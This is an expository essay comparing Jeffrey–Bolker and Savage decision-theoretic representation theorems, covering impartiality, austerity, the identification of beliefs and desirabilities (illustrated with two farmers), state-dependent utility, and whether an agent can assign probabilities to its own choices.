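She prefers "Monday or lost" to "Tuesday or lost". Monday and Tuesday are equally good, so the difference must come from how likely she thinks they are. "Tuesday or lost" is worse news because, given that news, she thinks the parcel is more likely to be lost. The observer concludes that she thinks Monday more likely than Tuesday. If she had been indifferent between the two disjunctions, he would have concluded that she thinks the days equally likely.

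When the third proposition is better than A and B, the preference reverses. "Monday or the refund" is worth (0.6 + 0.5) / 0.4 = 2.75, and "Tuesday or the refund" is worth (0.2 + 0.5) / 0.2 = 3.5. She now prefers the disjunction with Tuesday, because it gives her a better chance of the refund. This preference also implies that she thinks Monday is more likely than Tuesday.

Impartiality requires the test for equal probability to give the same result whichever third proposition the observer uses. Suppose A, B and C are incompatible with one another, A ~ B, and C is better or worse than both. If (A or C) ~ (B or C), then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D that is incompatible with A and B.

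Impartiality is hard to justify without assuming what the theorem is meant to prove. Broome objects that the test shows equal probability only because the value of a disjunction is a probability-weighted average, which is a result of expected utility theory. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same problem, since indifference between two opposite bets shows that the events are equally likely only if the agent weighs the prizes by probability. Jeffrey conceded that he included impartiality because the proof needs it.

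The Stanford Encyclopedia nevertheless argues that any reasonable person would satisfy the axiom. Suppose C is better than A and B. If the woman thought A less likely than B, she would prefer "A or C" to "B or C", because it gives her a higher chance of C. So if she is indifferent between the two, she must think A and B equally likely, and replacing C with D will not change that. This argument assumes less than expected utility theory does, because it needs only the idea that a higher chance of something better is an improvement. But it already treats her as having probabilities, so although it may persuade someone who thinks people have degrees of belief, it gives someone who wants to define belief in terms of preference no reason to accept the axiom.

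### Bolker's existence theorem

If the algebra is complete and atomless and the ranking satisfies ordering, continuity, averaging and impartiality, then there are two functions P and V such that

A ≽ B exactly when V(A) / P(A) ≥ V(B) / P(B).

P is a probability function that is positive for every proposition except F. V is a signed measure, meaning it adds up over incompatible propositions, as P does, but can be negative. The desirability of a proposition A is V(A) / P(A). Broome treats V, the product of probability and desirability, as a convenient construction with no psychological meaning of its own.

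The averaging formula holds because V and P are both additive. V is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for Monday (A) and 0 for a lost parcel (C), so V(A or C) = 0.6. Dividing by P(A or C) = 0.5 gives 1.2, as before.

An observer can turn these comparisons into numbers by dividing propositions, as he divided events for Savage. Suppose the woman also doesn't care whether the parcel comes on Monday morning, afternoon or evening, and the test shows that she finds each of these as likely as Tuesday. She must then think Monday three times as likely as Tuesday. This works for propositions she values equally. For others, her ranking may not determine how their probabilities compare, because several pairs of functions P and V can fit the same preferences.

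For any level of desirability x, the quantity x · P(A) − V(A) is negative if A is better than x, zero if A is exactly as good as x and positive if A is worse. Averaging and continuity guarantee that some additive function has this pattern of signs at each level. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that the functions for different levels come from the same P and V exactly when the agent's preferences also satisfy impartiality. An agent who satisfied only averaging could treat Monday as three times as likely as Tuesday when the alternative is a lost parcel, and a third as likely when the alternative is a refund. Her ranking would be consistent, but she would have no single set of beliefs for an observer to infer.

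Bolker (1998), in notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, compared the impartiality condition in *The Logic of Decision* with Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Like coins and gambles in other theories, impartiality lets an observer compare probabilities independently of what is at stake. But it applies only to disjunctions of propositions the agent thinks possible, so it doesn't bring back the impossible acts.

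An observer who has only an agent's preferences needs Bolker's theorem to show that probabilities and desirabilities matching them exist. If we already know the agent's beliefs and desires, we can describe her without Bolker's long list of assumptions. One reader of Herrmann and colleagues' post proposed adopting the averaging formula as an axiom instead, together with the laws of probability and the convention that T has desirability 0. This is simpler and has useful consequences. For example, the desirability of "not A" must be −P(A) · Des(A) / P(not A), so if A has probability 0.2 and desirability 4, "not A" has desirability −1.

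### Avoiding gambles and impossible events

Bolker and Jeffrey both thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events or lotteries that they feel cannot occur, an objection now known as the "Bolker objection". Broome traces the problem to other theories' use of gambles, which attach outcomes to events that may be unable to cause them. Jeffrey's theory instead combines outcomes by disjunction, which leaves causal relations as the agent believes them to be. Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

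Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin toss that decides whether there is a nuclear attack. Suppose the agent gives an attack a probability of 0.01 however the coin lands, and that an attack has utility −100 and peace has utility 0. Savage's act "attack on heads, peace on tails" has an expected utility of −50. The closest proposition in Jeffrey's algebra is "the coin lands heads and there is an attack, or it lands tails and there is peace", which she can rank without imagining that the coin decides whether there is an attack. The proposition's two parts have probabilities of 0.005 and 0.495, so its desirability is (0.005 × −100 + 0.495 × 0) / 0.5 = −1. This is also the desirability of T, because learning that the proposition is true would not change her probability of an attack.

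Bradley describes Savage's acts as combinations of conditionals, such as "if the coin lands heads, there is an attack, and if it lands tails, there is peace". On his view, Savage's formula applies to such conditionals and Jeffrey's to disjunctions, so the two theories don't contradict each other. Jeffrey's agent can also consider real bets, because "I bet $10 on horse A" is a proposition like any other if a bookmaker will take her money.

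Doing without arbitrary gambles also removes Savage's requirement that utilities be bounded. If utilities had no upper limit in his framework, we could attach prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on to events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize would add 1 to the expected utility, which would therefore be infinite. Broome points out that nobody can build this gamble in Jeffrey's theory, because the prizes come with their own probabilities, so desirabilities can be unbounded.

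Averaging itself excludes propositions of probability zero. Suppose A ≻ B and P(B) = 0. The formula then gives "A or B" the same desirability as A, but averaging requires "A or B" to be strictly worse than A. So the only proposition with probability zero is F, and F is not in the ranking. Bolker replied that we can leave out anything the agent gives probability zero.

Broome accepts excluding propositions of probability zero for one person but sees a difficulty for several. We can compare two people's rankings of the same propositions only if both people are certain of exactly the same things. A sailor who is sure her boat won't sink and a passenger who is not sure can't share an algebra that contains "the boat sinks". Mongin and Baccelli call the exclusion "unpalatable", because events of probability zero matter in game theory and whenever an agent makes decisions over time. The sailor may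 be certain at noon that the boat won't sink and find at one o'clock that it is sinking. Her noon ranking doesn't show what she would want then. Savage's framework includes the sinking only as a null event, so her noon preferences wouldn't show this either.

Another reader of the post observed that something can have probability zero and still be possible. A constant of nature might take any value within a range, and each exact value may have probability zero even though one of them is correct. In an atomless algebra, the agent can consider whether the constant lies in some narrow interval but not whether it has one exact value. This is a drawback of richness, because a physicist can consider whether a constant is exactly 2. Austerity in Herrmann and colleagues' formal sense treats "probability zero" and "impossible" as the same, but the example shows that they can differ.

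### How austere is the theory?

Jeffrey's agent never has to rank an impossible proposition, so the theory satisfies austerity as Herrmann and colleagues define it. But it may still require preferences that a real agent can't provide. Completeness requires her to rank propositions such as "my parcel is lost or my neighbour is learning Greek", and disjunctions with infinitely many parts. These propositions are possible, but few people have any attitude to them before someone asks.

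Atomlessness is harder to reconcile with the spirit of austerity. The usual justification appeals to endless coin tosses. But a person may be sure that nobody will ever toss a coin a trillion trillion times. Propositions describing such long sequences are then impossible for her and don't belong in her algebra. We could instead ask how the coin would land if someone tossed it, but that reintroduces the hypothetical questions that strong austerity is supposed to exclude. In any case, an agent with limited memory can't distinguish infinitely many propositions. Savage's P6 has the same difficulty.

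Mongin and Baccelli cite theorems by Domotor in 1978 and by Gravel, Marchant and Sen in 2018 for agents that make only finitely many distinctions. Under axioms similar to Bolker's, these theorems establish that a probability function and a desirability function exist for a finite algebra. They don't establish how many other pairs of functions would fit, which an observer also needs to know. Savage's approach has better finite substitutes, such as Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 theorem, which needs only finitely many states.

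The reader who defended the richness of Savage's framework also argued that Jeffrey and Bolker demand more than Savage does, because his agent only has to report a ranking, whereas theirs must rank a much more structured and "theory-laden" set of objects. This underestimates how much structure Savage needs, since his observer must first find suitable states. But the criticism is right that Jeffrey's observer needs some of the agent's beliefs before he can infer the others. He must know which events she considers impossible before he can write down the algebra, whereas Savage's observer can usually discover this by finding the null events.

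Jeffrey's observer can also learn less from choices. An agent chooses among the propositions she can make true, such as "I buy the boat". She can't choose whether "the boat arrives on Monday or is lost" is true, so her behaviour may never reveal how she ranks it, and the observer has to ask her or rely on some other sign of what she hopes for. Savage's strange acts are at least things she could choose in an imaginary world, so his observer asks what she would choose if she had options she considers impossible. Jeffrey's observer asks instead what she would rather have true, among things she may be unable to affect.

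### Preferences without complete worlds

Another argument for Jeffrey's framework is about the domain of the utility function. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticizes a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, an agent's utility function assigns a number to every world, and a computer could calculate that number to any accuracy. The value of an event, such as "I get married", is the average utility of the worlds in which it happens.

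Demski objects that agents think about events, not complete worlds. He finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions over worlds, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a world would be an event so specific that it settles every question, and an atomless algebra contains no such event. The agent needs desirabilities only for the propositions she can think about, and these desirabilities must satisfy the averaging formula.

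The mathematics partly supports him. Bolker notes that in the standard example, where desirability is an average over a set of points, P and V determine a utility function on the points. But changing that function at a single point doesn't affect any desirability, because the point has probability zero. So no preference could reveal the utility of a single point, which represents one complete world, and an observer loses nothing by ignoring it.

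Demski also argues that the framework can handle preferences that reductive utility excludes. His example is an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. If we write a world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button, a program can search for the 1 and return 10 when it finds one. In a world of endless zeros, the program searches forever and never returns −10, so the utility function is not computable.

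But the agent doesn't need to evaluate whole worlds. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. Its expected utility is 0 at the start. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days without a press, the probability is 1/5 and the expected utility is −6. The agent can easily compute each update, even though the utility of the endless world is hard to compute.

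A reviewer whose comments were published with Demski's essay agrees that defining values on microscopic physical descriptions is a problem, particularly for an agent whose understanding of physics may change. But the reviewer thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms propositions or how desirabilities should respond to observations. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions and gives an example in which Demski's method fails. In the example, a computer program is chosen at random, and the agent presses the button on day n exactly when the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of a press on any given day, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually halts, which no algorithm can compute.

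The reviewer's example shows that evaluating events instead of worlds doesn't always make expected utilities computable. Demski's first example worked because he chose convenient probabilities. In a later comment, he separated three points that his essay had combined: we can define beliefs directly on events, we can define utilities on them too, and uncomputable utility functions then look less strange. The reviewer's example counts against using the third point as a reason to prefer the framework, but it doesn't affect the first two. An observer needs only those two to ask about propositions without first constructing a set of complete worlds.

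## How tightly does each framework pin down beliefs and values?

Even a complete preference ranking may fit several combinations of beliefs and values. Economists call this the problem of identification. In Jeffrey's framework, a ranking almost always fits a whole family of these combinations. Savage's theorem gives the agent a single probability function, but only under an assumption about her values that her choices can't confirm.

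### Two farmers with the same preferences

Two farmers each think that one of three things will happen to their crops:

| Proposition | First farmer: probability | First farmer: desirability | Second farmer: probability | Second farmer: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a good harvest | 1/2 | 1 | 5/8 | 0.8 |
| B: an ordinary harvest | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C: a flood destroys the crop | 1/4 | −2 | 1/8 | −4 |

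The second farmer thinks a flood less likely than the first does, but dreads it more. Jeffrey's averaging formula gives the desirability of every disjunction:

| Proposition | First farmer | Second farmer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 |
| A or B | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A or C | 0 | 0 |
| A or B or C | 0 | 0 |
| B or C | −1 | −1.33 |
| C | −2 | −4 |

The numbers differ, but both columns put the propositions in the same order. An observer who knows only that order can't tell whether a farmer fears a more likely, milder disaster or a rarer, worse one. Adding finer propositions wouldn't help the observer. If the farmers also consider a coin toss that neither cares about, each thinks "flood and heads" is half as likely as "flood" and exactly as bad, so their rankings still match.

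They agree because V, the product of probability and desirability, is the same for both: 0.5 for a good harvest, 0 for an ordinary one and −0.5 for a flood. Bolker's uniqueness theorem covers all cases of this kind. If P and V represent a ranking, another pair P′ and V′ represents the same ranking exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP,

where ad − bc > 0, cV(T) + d = 1, and cV(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every proposition A in the ranking. The inequality ad − bc > 0 keeps the order from reversing. The other two conditions give T a probability of 1 and keep all probabilities positive.

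Broome simplifies the theorem by setting the desirability of T at 0 in both representations, which makes b = 0 and d = 1. Then

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · Des(A))

Des′(A) = a · Des(A) / (1 + c · Des(A)).

The number a only changes the unit of desirability. If c is positive, it shifts probability towards good propositions, and if negative, towards bad ones. The change in desirabilities offsets this shift. We get the second farmer's probabilities and desirabilities from the first's by setting a = 1 and c = 1/4. The probability of a flood falls from 1/4 to 1/4 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/8, and its desirability falls from −2 to −2 / (1/2) = −4.

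Any c between −1 and 1/2 keeps the farmer's probabilities positive. With c = −1/2, a flood has probability 1/2 and desirability −1, while a good harvest has probability 1/4 and desirability 2. So the observer can't tell whether she thinks a flood is more or less likely than a good harvest. He knows only that her probability for a flood is between 0 and 3/4.

He can be sure of some of her beliefs. An ordinary harvest is exactly as good as T, so its factor is 1 and its probability is 1/4 in every representation. Two propositions that she values equally have the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes, which is why the test with the parcel worked. He can therefore learn most from the ranking about the farmer's beliefs on matters where she doesn't mind what happens, and least about the disasters and windfalls that an observer would probably most like to ask about.

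### The same ambiguity in two dimensions

We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and V as the vertical one, so that the slope of the arrow is the proposition's desirability. For the first farmer, A is the arrow to (1/2, 1/2), B the arrow to (1/4, 0) and C the arrow to (1/4, −1/2). We find the arrow for a disjunction of incompatible propositions by laying their arrows end to end. All three together reach (1, 0), the tip of the arrow for T.

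To get the second farmer's arrows from the first's, we slide the tip of each arrow sideways by a quarter of its height. The tip of A moves right to 5/8, the tip of C moves left to 1/8, and B stays put. Every slope except B's changes, but their order stays the same as long as no arrow becomes vertical, which would give its proposition probability zero.

Bolker describes the same geometry using functions instead of arrows. The sums of multiples of P and V form a plane, and he shows that the agent's preferences are impartial exactly when the functions that represent them lie in a plane. Any function in the plane that is positive for every proposition can serve as the agent's probability function once we rescale it to give T the value 1. These functions usually fill a wedge, so there are many candidates. If the wedge narrows to a single line, only one probability function remains.

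### The exception

If desirability is unbounded both above and below, the agent's preferences determine her probabilities uniquely and her desirabilities up to a positive affine transformation, as in Savage's theorem. This is because 1 + c · Des(A) must be positive for every A. So c can't be negative if some propositions are arbitrarily good, and it can't be positive if some are arbitrarily bad, which leaves only c = 0 when there are propositions of both kinds. Savage's own agents can't meet this condition, because their utilities are bounded.

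An observer would find it hard to establish that an agent belongs to this exceptional class. Broome points out that a desirability function with no limit in just one direction may lack one only because of the representation chosen. If an agent's desirabilities have no upper limit and c = 1/4, a desirability of 1,000 becomes 1,000/251, or about 3.98, and no proposition reaches 4. The reverse transformation makes a bounded function unbounded, so a lack of limits doesn't show that the agent wants anything very strongly.

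An agent whose desirabilities are unbounded in both directions has no best or worst prospect, but neither do some agents with bounded desirabilities. Jeffrey found a necessary and sufficient condition for desirabilities to be unbounded in both directions, which Broome considers "intuitively opaque". No finite number of comparisons between prospects could confirm that an agent meets it, since any finite set of comparisons that fits an unbounded desirability function also fits a bounded one.

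### More propositions don't help

Jeffrey's agent usually ranks more things than Savage's agent does, so the observer has more comparisons to work from. In the earlier case of 10 states and 5 consequences, Savage's agent ranked 5¹⁰ acts. If Jeffrey's agent thinks each consequence is possible in each state, she distinguishes 50 combinations of a state and a consequence. Any non-empty set of these combinations is a proposition, so she ranks 2⁵⁰ − 1 propositions. That is about 1.1 quadrillion, more than 100 million times the number of acts.

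Austerity reduces the number of propositions only when the agent rules out many combinations. There are fewer propositions than acts only if she thinks at most 23 of the 50 combinations are possible. In Savage's omelet problem, each of the six consequences can occur in only one state, but the cook still has to rank 2⁶ − 1 = 63 propositions, compared with 36 acts.

The observer has trouble telling the farmers apart because he can make only certain kinds of comparison. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey both thought their framework pins down beliefs and values less tightly than Savage's because it lacks arbitrary gambles. Suppose we could offer the farmers a choice between an ordinary harvest and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of a good harvest and a 1/4 chance of a flood. The gamble is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 to the first farmer, who would accept it, and 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.4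 to the second, who would refuse. This single choice would tell them apart, but they would have to imagine a lottery that controls whether the river floods.

Adding gambles that an agent could really take doesn't solve the problem, because Bolker's theorem still applies to an algebra that includes them. For example, a walker at a fork in the road knows that one path leads to an inn. She gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of where the inn is and which way she goes. Reaching the inn has desirability 1 and missing it has desirability −1. With c = 1/2, the two combinations in which she reaches the inn get probability 3/8 each and desirability 2/3, and the other two get probability 1/8 each and desirability −2.

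The first representation describes someone who regards her choice of path as a blind guess. The second describes someone who thinks she has a 3/4 chance of guessing right and would be much more upset by a mistake. Both rank the options the same way, so an observer can't tell from the ranking whether an agent considers her choice independent of the state of the world. Savage's observer has to know this before he starts.

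### Savage's single probability function

The uniqueness in Savage's theorem holds only among representations in which each consequence has the same utility in every state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) shows how much the probabilities and utilities can vary without that restriction. Let p be the probability function from the theorem, and let q be any other that is positive in the same states. If we replace p with q and multiply all utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s), then probability times utility stays the same in every state, so every act keeps its expected utility.

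For example, a bettor gives rain a probability of 0.5, and $100 has utility 1 for her in any weather. We can raise the probability of rain to 0.8 and keep the value of her bets the same if we multiply her utilities by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in rain and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in dry weather. A bet that pays $100 if it rains was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and is now worth 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A bet that pays $100 if it stays dry was also worth 0.5 and is now worth 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. So a person who thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and values money equally in both, makes the same choices as a person who is 80% sure of rain but gets four times as much utility from money when it is dry.

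The second person satisfies both P3 and P4. P3 concerns only the order of the consequences in each state, which doesn't change when utilities are multiplied by a positive number. She satisfies P4 because the multiplier for each state applies to all prizes alike.

P4 does exclude people whose multiplier varies with the prize. For example, someone violates it by being indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and $100 if it stays dry, but preferring to win a beach chair if it stays dry. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) shows that dropping P4 from Savage's axioms gives the general theory of state-dependent expected utility. Even with P4, a person's preferences don't reveal whether a state changes the importance of every prize by the same factor. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, therefore describes state-independent utility as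 a "convention" that the axioms don't imply.

The convention can make an observer badly misjudge someone's beliefs. In his 1971 letter to Savage, Aumann imagined a man who loves his wife and is waiting for her to have a dangerous operation. He may think she has an even chance of surviving and still much prefer a bet that pays $100 if she survives to one that pays $100 if she dies, because money would mean little to him without her. If money would be worth only a quarter as much to him then, he bets like someone who values money equally either way and gives her an 80% chance of surviving. Savage could treat "$100 with my wife" and "$100 without her" as different consequences, but only by adding more impossible acts to the domain.

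Even when nobody's feelings are involved, the inferred probability may depend on how the observer measures the prizes. Baccelli adapts an example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, whose 1990 work made the problem widely known. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if a tariff bill fails and half a euro if it passes. A trader is indifferent between $100 if the bill fails and $100 if it passes. In euros, she is indifferent between €100 if it fails and €50 if it passes. Assume her utility is proportional to money. If the observer treats the value of a dollar to her as constant, he concludes that she gives the bill a 1/2 chance of failing. If he treats the value of a euro as constant, he concludes that she gives it a 1/3 chance of failing, which fits all her choices equally well.

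Jeffrey's observer can learn more here, if the agent can tell him which news she would welcome more. He can ask the bettor whether she would rather learn that it is raining and she has $100, or that it is dry and she has $100. If she values money equally in all weather and doesn't otherwise care whether it rains, she is indifferent. If $100 has a utility of 0.625 for her in rain and 2.5 in dry weather, she prefers the second. Savage's observer can't ask this because every act assigns an outcome to every state, so the agent never chooses between rain and dry weather. For the same reason, the husband's bets show how much $100 would add to his life in each case but not how terrible losing his wife would be.

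So neither theorem always identifies beliefs better. If the observer can assume state-independent utility, Savage's theorem gives exact probabilities and Bolker's usually doesn't. Without that assumption, Savage's theorem allows any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1, while Bolker's theorem leaves open only the choice of c, and fixes the probability of rain if the agent doesn't mind whether it rains.

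### Beliefs that don't obey the laws of probability

Both uniqueness theorems assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, drops that assumption, so his formula 9p + 1 can fit the same preferences. In his system, the score for "A or B" is the sum of the two scores minus 1, so the sailor's two scores of 5.5 combine to 10, the score for certainty.

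*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds other rivals. One replaces p with 10ᵖ and multiplies where expected utility adds. The sailor's belief in each possibility is then about 3.16, and the boat scores 10¹¹⁰ and her home town 10¹⁰⁰, instead of 110 and 100. Another uses a risk function, which turns degrees of belief into the weights the agent gives to outcomes. Suppose the sailor's degree of belief is always the square root of p, so she is about 71% confident that the boat is seaworthy, but she is cautious and squares her degrees of belief to get the weights. She then acts exactly like someone who is 50% confident and not cautious.

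An observer doesn't need to worry about all of these equally. The philosopher Alan Hájek replied to Zynda that rational degrees of belief must satisfy the standard axioms of probability, and 9p + 1 doesn't. *Realism and Representations* answers that a degree of belief is a psychological state, not a number, so different numbers can describe the same state. It treats 9p + 1 and 10ᵖ as alternative notations for ordinary probabilities, but the risk function and state-dependent utility as different accounts of the agent's mind.

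This seems right, and by the same standard the two farmers also differ in more than notation. Zynda's formula never changes which of two events an agent thinks more likely, but the farmers rank a flood and an ordinary harvest differently. The first thinks a flood is as likely as an ordinary harvest, and the second thinks it is half as likely.

### What further evidence would settle the matter?

One way to keep inferring beliefs from choices alone is to study agents who influence the events in question, a situation economists call moral hazard. The economist Jacques Drèze showed in 1961 how this can help. For example, a salesman might give a deal a 0.5 chance of closing under one contract, but work harder under a contract that rewards him for closing it, raising the chance to 0.8.

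In the rain example, dividing probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 by the multipliers 0.625 and 2.5 gave 0.8 and 0.2. Under the salesman's second contract, dividing 0.8 and 0.2 by the same multipliers would give 1.28 and 0.08, which add up to 1.36 and so aren't probabilities. Only multipliers of 1 and 1 work for both contracts. Baccelli proves more generally that no rival representation exists if the agent's acts give rise to as many linearly independent probability functions as there are states. Baccelli assumes that influencing events doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility, and that the utility of a consequence in a given state doesn't also depend on the act.

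Baccelli adds that agents don't strictly need to influence events. Some agents have a set of probability functions instead of one, and judge each act by the function that gives it the lowest expected utility. Different acts may then be judged by different probabilities, and the same proof applies. But such a set may reflect dislike of uncertainty as well as belief, and the problem remains unsolved for agents who maximize expected utility and can't influence events.

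*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, by Karni, also relies on agents who can act on the world. Each agent chooses a plan that specifies an action and a bet for each observation she might make. From her choices, an observer can identify which bets are worth the same to her whatever happens, without assuming that money has a constant value.

Other repairs require the agent to answer hypothetical questions. In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, the agent has a second preference relation, over lotteries whose prizes include the state. For example, she compares an even chance of "rain and $100" or "dry and nothing" with an even chance of "rain and nothing" or "dry and $100". Each lottery fixes the odds of rain, so her own opinion about the weather doesn't affect her answer. If she prefers the second lottery, money matters more to her in dry weather, and the observer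 can correct for this when interpreting her bets. But this method violates austerity, because the observer has to ask her about lotteries that control the weather.

In Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, state-dependent preferences again fit many probability functions, and economic considerations select one of them. That may be enough for an economist who needs a definition, but an observer still can't tell from it which function represents the agent's beliefs.

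Samet and Schmeidler (2018), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, bring Jeffrey's kind of ranking into Savage's framework. Their example is an author who submits a paper to a journal. Once she has chosen the journal, each state determines whether it accepts the paper, asks for revisions or rejects it, so she can rank events by how welcome they would be. Her ranking reveals how likely she thinks it is that Alice was the referee, given that the journal accepts the paper, but not how likely she thinks acceptance is. The probability functions that fit her ranking range from pessimistic to optimistic, each with its own utilities, as with the farmers.

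To get a unique answer, Samet and Schmeidler compare her rankings across different acts. Suppose some event would lead to acceptance at one journal and rejection at another. Reading her ranking for the first journal more optimistically means assigning that event a higher probability, while reading her ranking for the second more optimistically means assigning it a lower one. No single change in her beliefs and utilities works for both. But the proof uses every act that gives each consequence some chance, so it brings back most of the impossible acts that Jeffrey wanted to avoid. It also assumes state-independent utility again, meaning that nothing else matters to the author once she knows what happened to the paper.

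Bradley extends Jeffrey's algebra with conditional prospects such as "if the harvest isn't good, there will be a flood". His rule averages the values of the cases where the "if" clause is true and where it is false, weighted by their probabilities. For the first farmer, this prospect is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −0.5. "If there is no flood, the harvest will be ordinary" is also worth 1/4 × (−2) + 3/4 × 0 = −0.5, so she is indifferent. For the second farmer, the two prospects are worth 5/8 × 0.8 + 3/8 × (−4) = −1 and 1/8 × (−4) + 7/8 × 0 = −0.5, so she prefers the second. Preferences over such conditionals determine unique probabilities, and desirabilities that are unique up to a change of scale, without the assumption that values are the same in every state.

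The farmers have to understand these conditionals in line with Adams' Thesis, which Bradley adopts. Under this thesis, the degree of belief in "if X, then Y" is the conditional probability of Y given X. David Lewis and others proved that this can't hold in general if conditionals obey the ordinary Boolean laws, and Bradley gives up those laws for conditionals. His domain also includes conditionals corresponding to Savage's strange acts, such as the one about the coin and the nuclear attack. The agent can regard that conditional as a possible coincidence, but she may have no clear idea how much she would want it to be true.

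It is simpler to ask the agent which of two things she thinks more likely. Jeffrey suggested in 1974 that a theorem could start from two rankings of propositions, one by confidence and one by preference, and James Joyce proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1999. If the farmer says that a flood is exactly as likely as an ordinary harvest, c must be 0 and the observer knows that she is the first farmer. One such answer is enough because c is the only thing in doubt apart from the scale of desirability. She can answer without imagining anything impossible.

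Elliott compares Joyce's approach with his own in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*. Joyce imposes enough conditions on the confidence ranking to determine the probabilities without using preferences. A ranking of a few events can sometimes do this. If someone thinks that horses 2, 3 and 4 in a four-horse race are equally likely to win, and that horse 1 is as likely to win as horses 2 and 3 together, the probabilities must be 2/5 for horse 1 and 1/5 for each of the others. But if there are only two horses and she thinks only that horse 1 is more likely to win, any probability above 1/2 for horse 1 fits her ranking.

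Elliott's theorem assumes much less about confidence. It derives the numbers from preferences, starting with utilities, as Ramsey did. If the bettor is indifferent between a prize worth 1 if horse 1 wins and a prize worth 3 if horse 2 wins, she must think horse 1 is three times as likely to win as horse 2, which gives horse 1 a probability of 3/4. This calculation assumes that each prize has the same value to her whichever horse wins.

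The confidence ranking lets the observer check that assumption. If the husband says that his wife is as likely to die as to survive, but is indifferent between getting $100 if she survives and $400 if she dies, then how much he values money must depend on whether she survives. The observer can learn this only by trusting what he says about his beliefs, which gives up the original aim of inferring beliefs from preferences alone.

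## Can an agent have beliefs about its own choices, and what do its choices then reveal?

Unlike Savage's framework, Jeffrey's assigns probabilities to an agent's own acts. Some philosophers count this in Savage's favour, because they doubt anyone can predict a choice while still making it. The dispute matters to an observer for two reasons. If agents do have beliefs about their own acts, Savage's theorem leaves out part of what they believe. And an agent who treats her choice as evidence about the world may choose differently from one who doesn't, even if both want the same things.

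### The case for self-prediction

Herrmann and colleagues treat an agent as part of the physical world, so she can have beliefs about her own next act just as she can about other things in it. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives everyday examples of such beliefs. A diner still reading the wine list can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than her drinking petrol. Someone weighing two job offers may think she has become more likely to accept one when the dean raises the salary by $10,000, although she hasn't decided yet. Hájek also imagines that you read about an unnamed person's options and habits, form a view of what that person will choose, and then discover that the person is you. It would be odd if the discovery left you with no view about the choice.

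The philosopher Huw Price has argued that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she has more evidence than anyone else. Other people may also know how she has chosen before, but only she can notice her slight inclination towards, say, red wine.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, proposed that no model of a decision should contain probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. One of his arguments is that, to choose well, the agent only needs to know what each act would probably lead to and how much she would like the result. She then takes the act she likes best, however likely she thought she was to take it, so an observer couldn't work out the probabilities she gave to her acts from her choices.

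Spohn's other argument is about bets, and Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, develops a version of it. Suppose the diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red. At any price below $10, she should buy the bet and order red, because she then gets both the wine she prefers and a profit. If her betting rate measures her belief, she must be certain that she will order red. But then white is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to choose between. Principles of rational choice would never exclude any of an agent's options, because she would already have ruled out the bad ones by predicting that she would choose rationally. Levi wants these principles to be able to exclude options, so he denies that an agent can assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between.

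Levi says that an agent can't use such probabilities to calculate expected values, which makes them useless for deliberation. He doesn't say that she contradicts herself by having them.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines both philosophers' arguments. In a passage Levi quotes, Rabinowicz objects that a diner with any doubt about whether she will order red should hesitate to pay $10 for a bet that can't return more than $10. Levi answers that the diner controls both the order and the bet, so the doubt does not arise.

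Hájek rejects the inference from bets to beliefs. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone promised him a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying. Some bets change what they are supposed to measure, including bets on one's own choices. He also denies that a rational agent must be certain of choosing rationally. Even if she is certain of that, she may need time to work out which option is best, and until she does, the other options remain possibilities.

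Hájek's reply defeats the argument from bets, but it doesn't help an observer. If a bet on red makes the diner order red, the observer can't use the bet to find out how likely the diner thought she was to order red before it was offered.

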